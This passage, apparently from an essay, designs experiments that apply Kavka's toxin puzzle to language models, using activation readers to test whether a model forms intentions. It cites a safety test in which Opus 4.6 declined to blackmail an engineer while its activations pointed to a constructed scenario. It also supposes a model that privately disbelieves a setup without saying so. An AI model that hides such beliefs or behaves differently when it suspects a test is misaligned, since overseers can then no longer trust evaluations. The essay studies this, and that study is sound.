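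Mele's rule implies that a model that can foresee its own refusal won't intend to drink, so the reading should already be low in the version with a warning, but not in the version where the news comes as a surprise. If the reading is high despite the warning and the model then refuses, either the model lacks that foresight or the probe is detecting something less than an intention. If the reading is high and the model runs the toxin, while correctly stating that doing so will earn nothing, it is behaving as McClennen and Gauthier recommend.

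The model would also have to believe the money is real, as Kavka's scientist does. Activation readers may help check this. In a safety test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Opus declined and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a constructed scenario. A model that thought the billionaire was made up, but didn't say so, might run the toxin because nothing seemed to be at stake.

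If the model ran the toxin, the researchers still wouldn't know whether it was following Gauthier or policy selection, since both can recommend running it. They could try to find out with a version of the bad batch, announcing only after the payment that the toxin would do $50,000 worth of damage. A model that followed Gauthier would still run it, but a policy selector would refuse if it knew that the reading hadn't covered this case.
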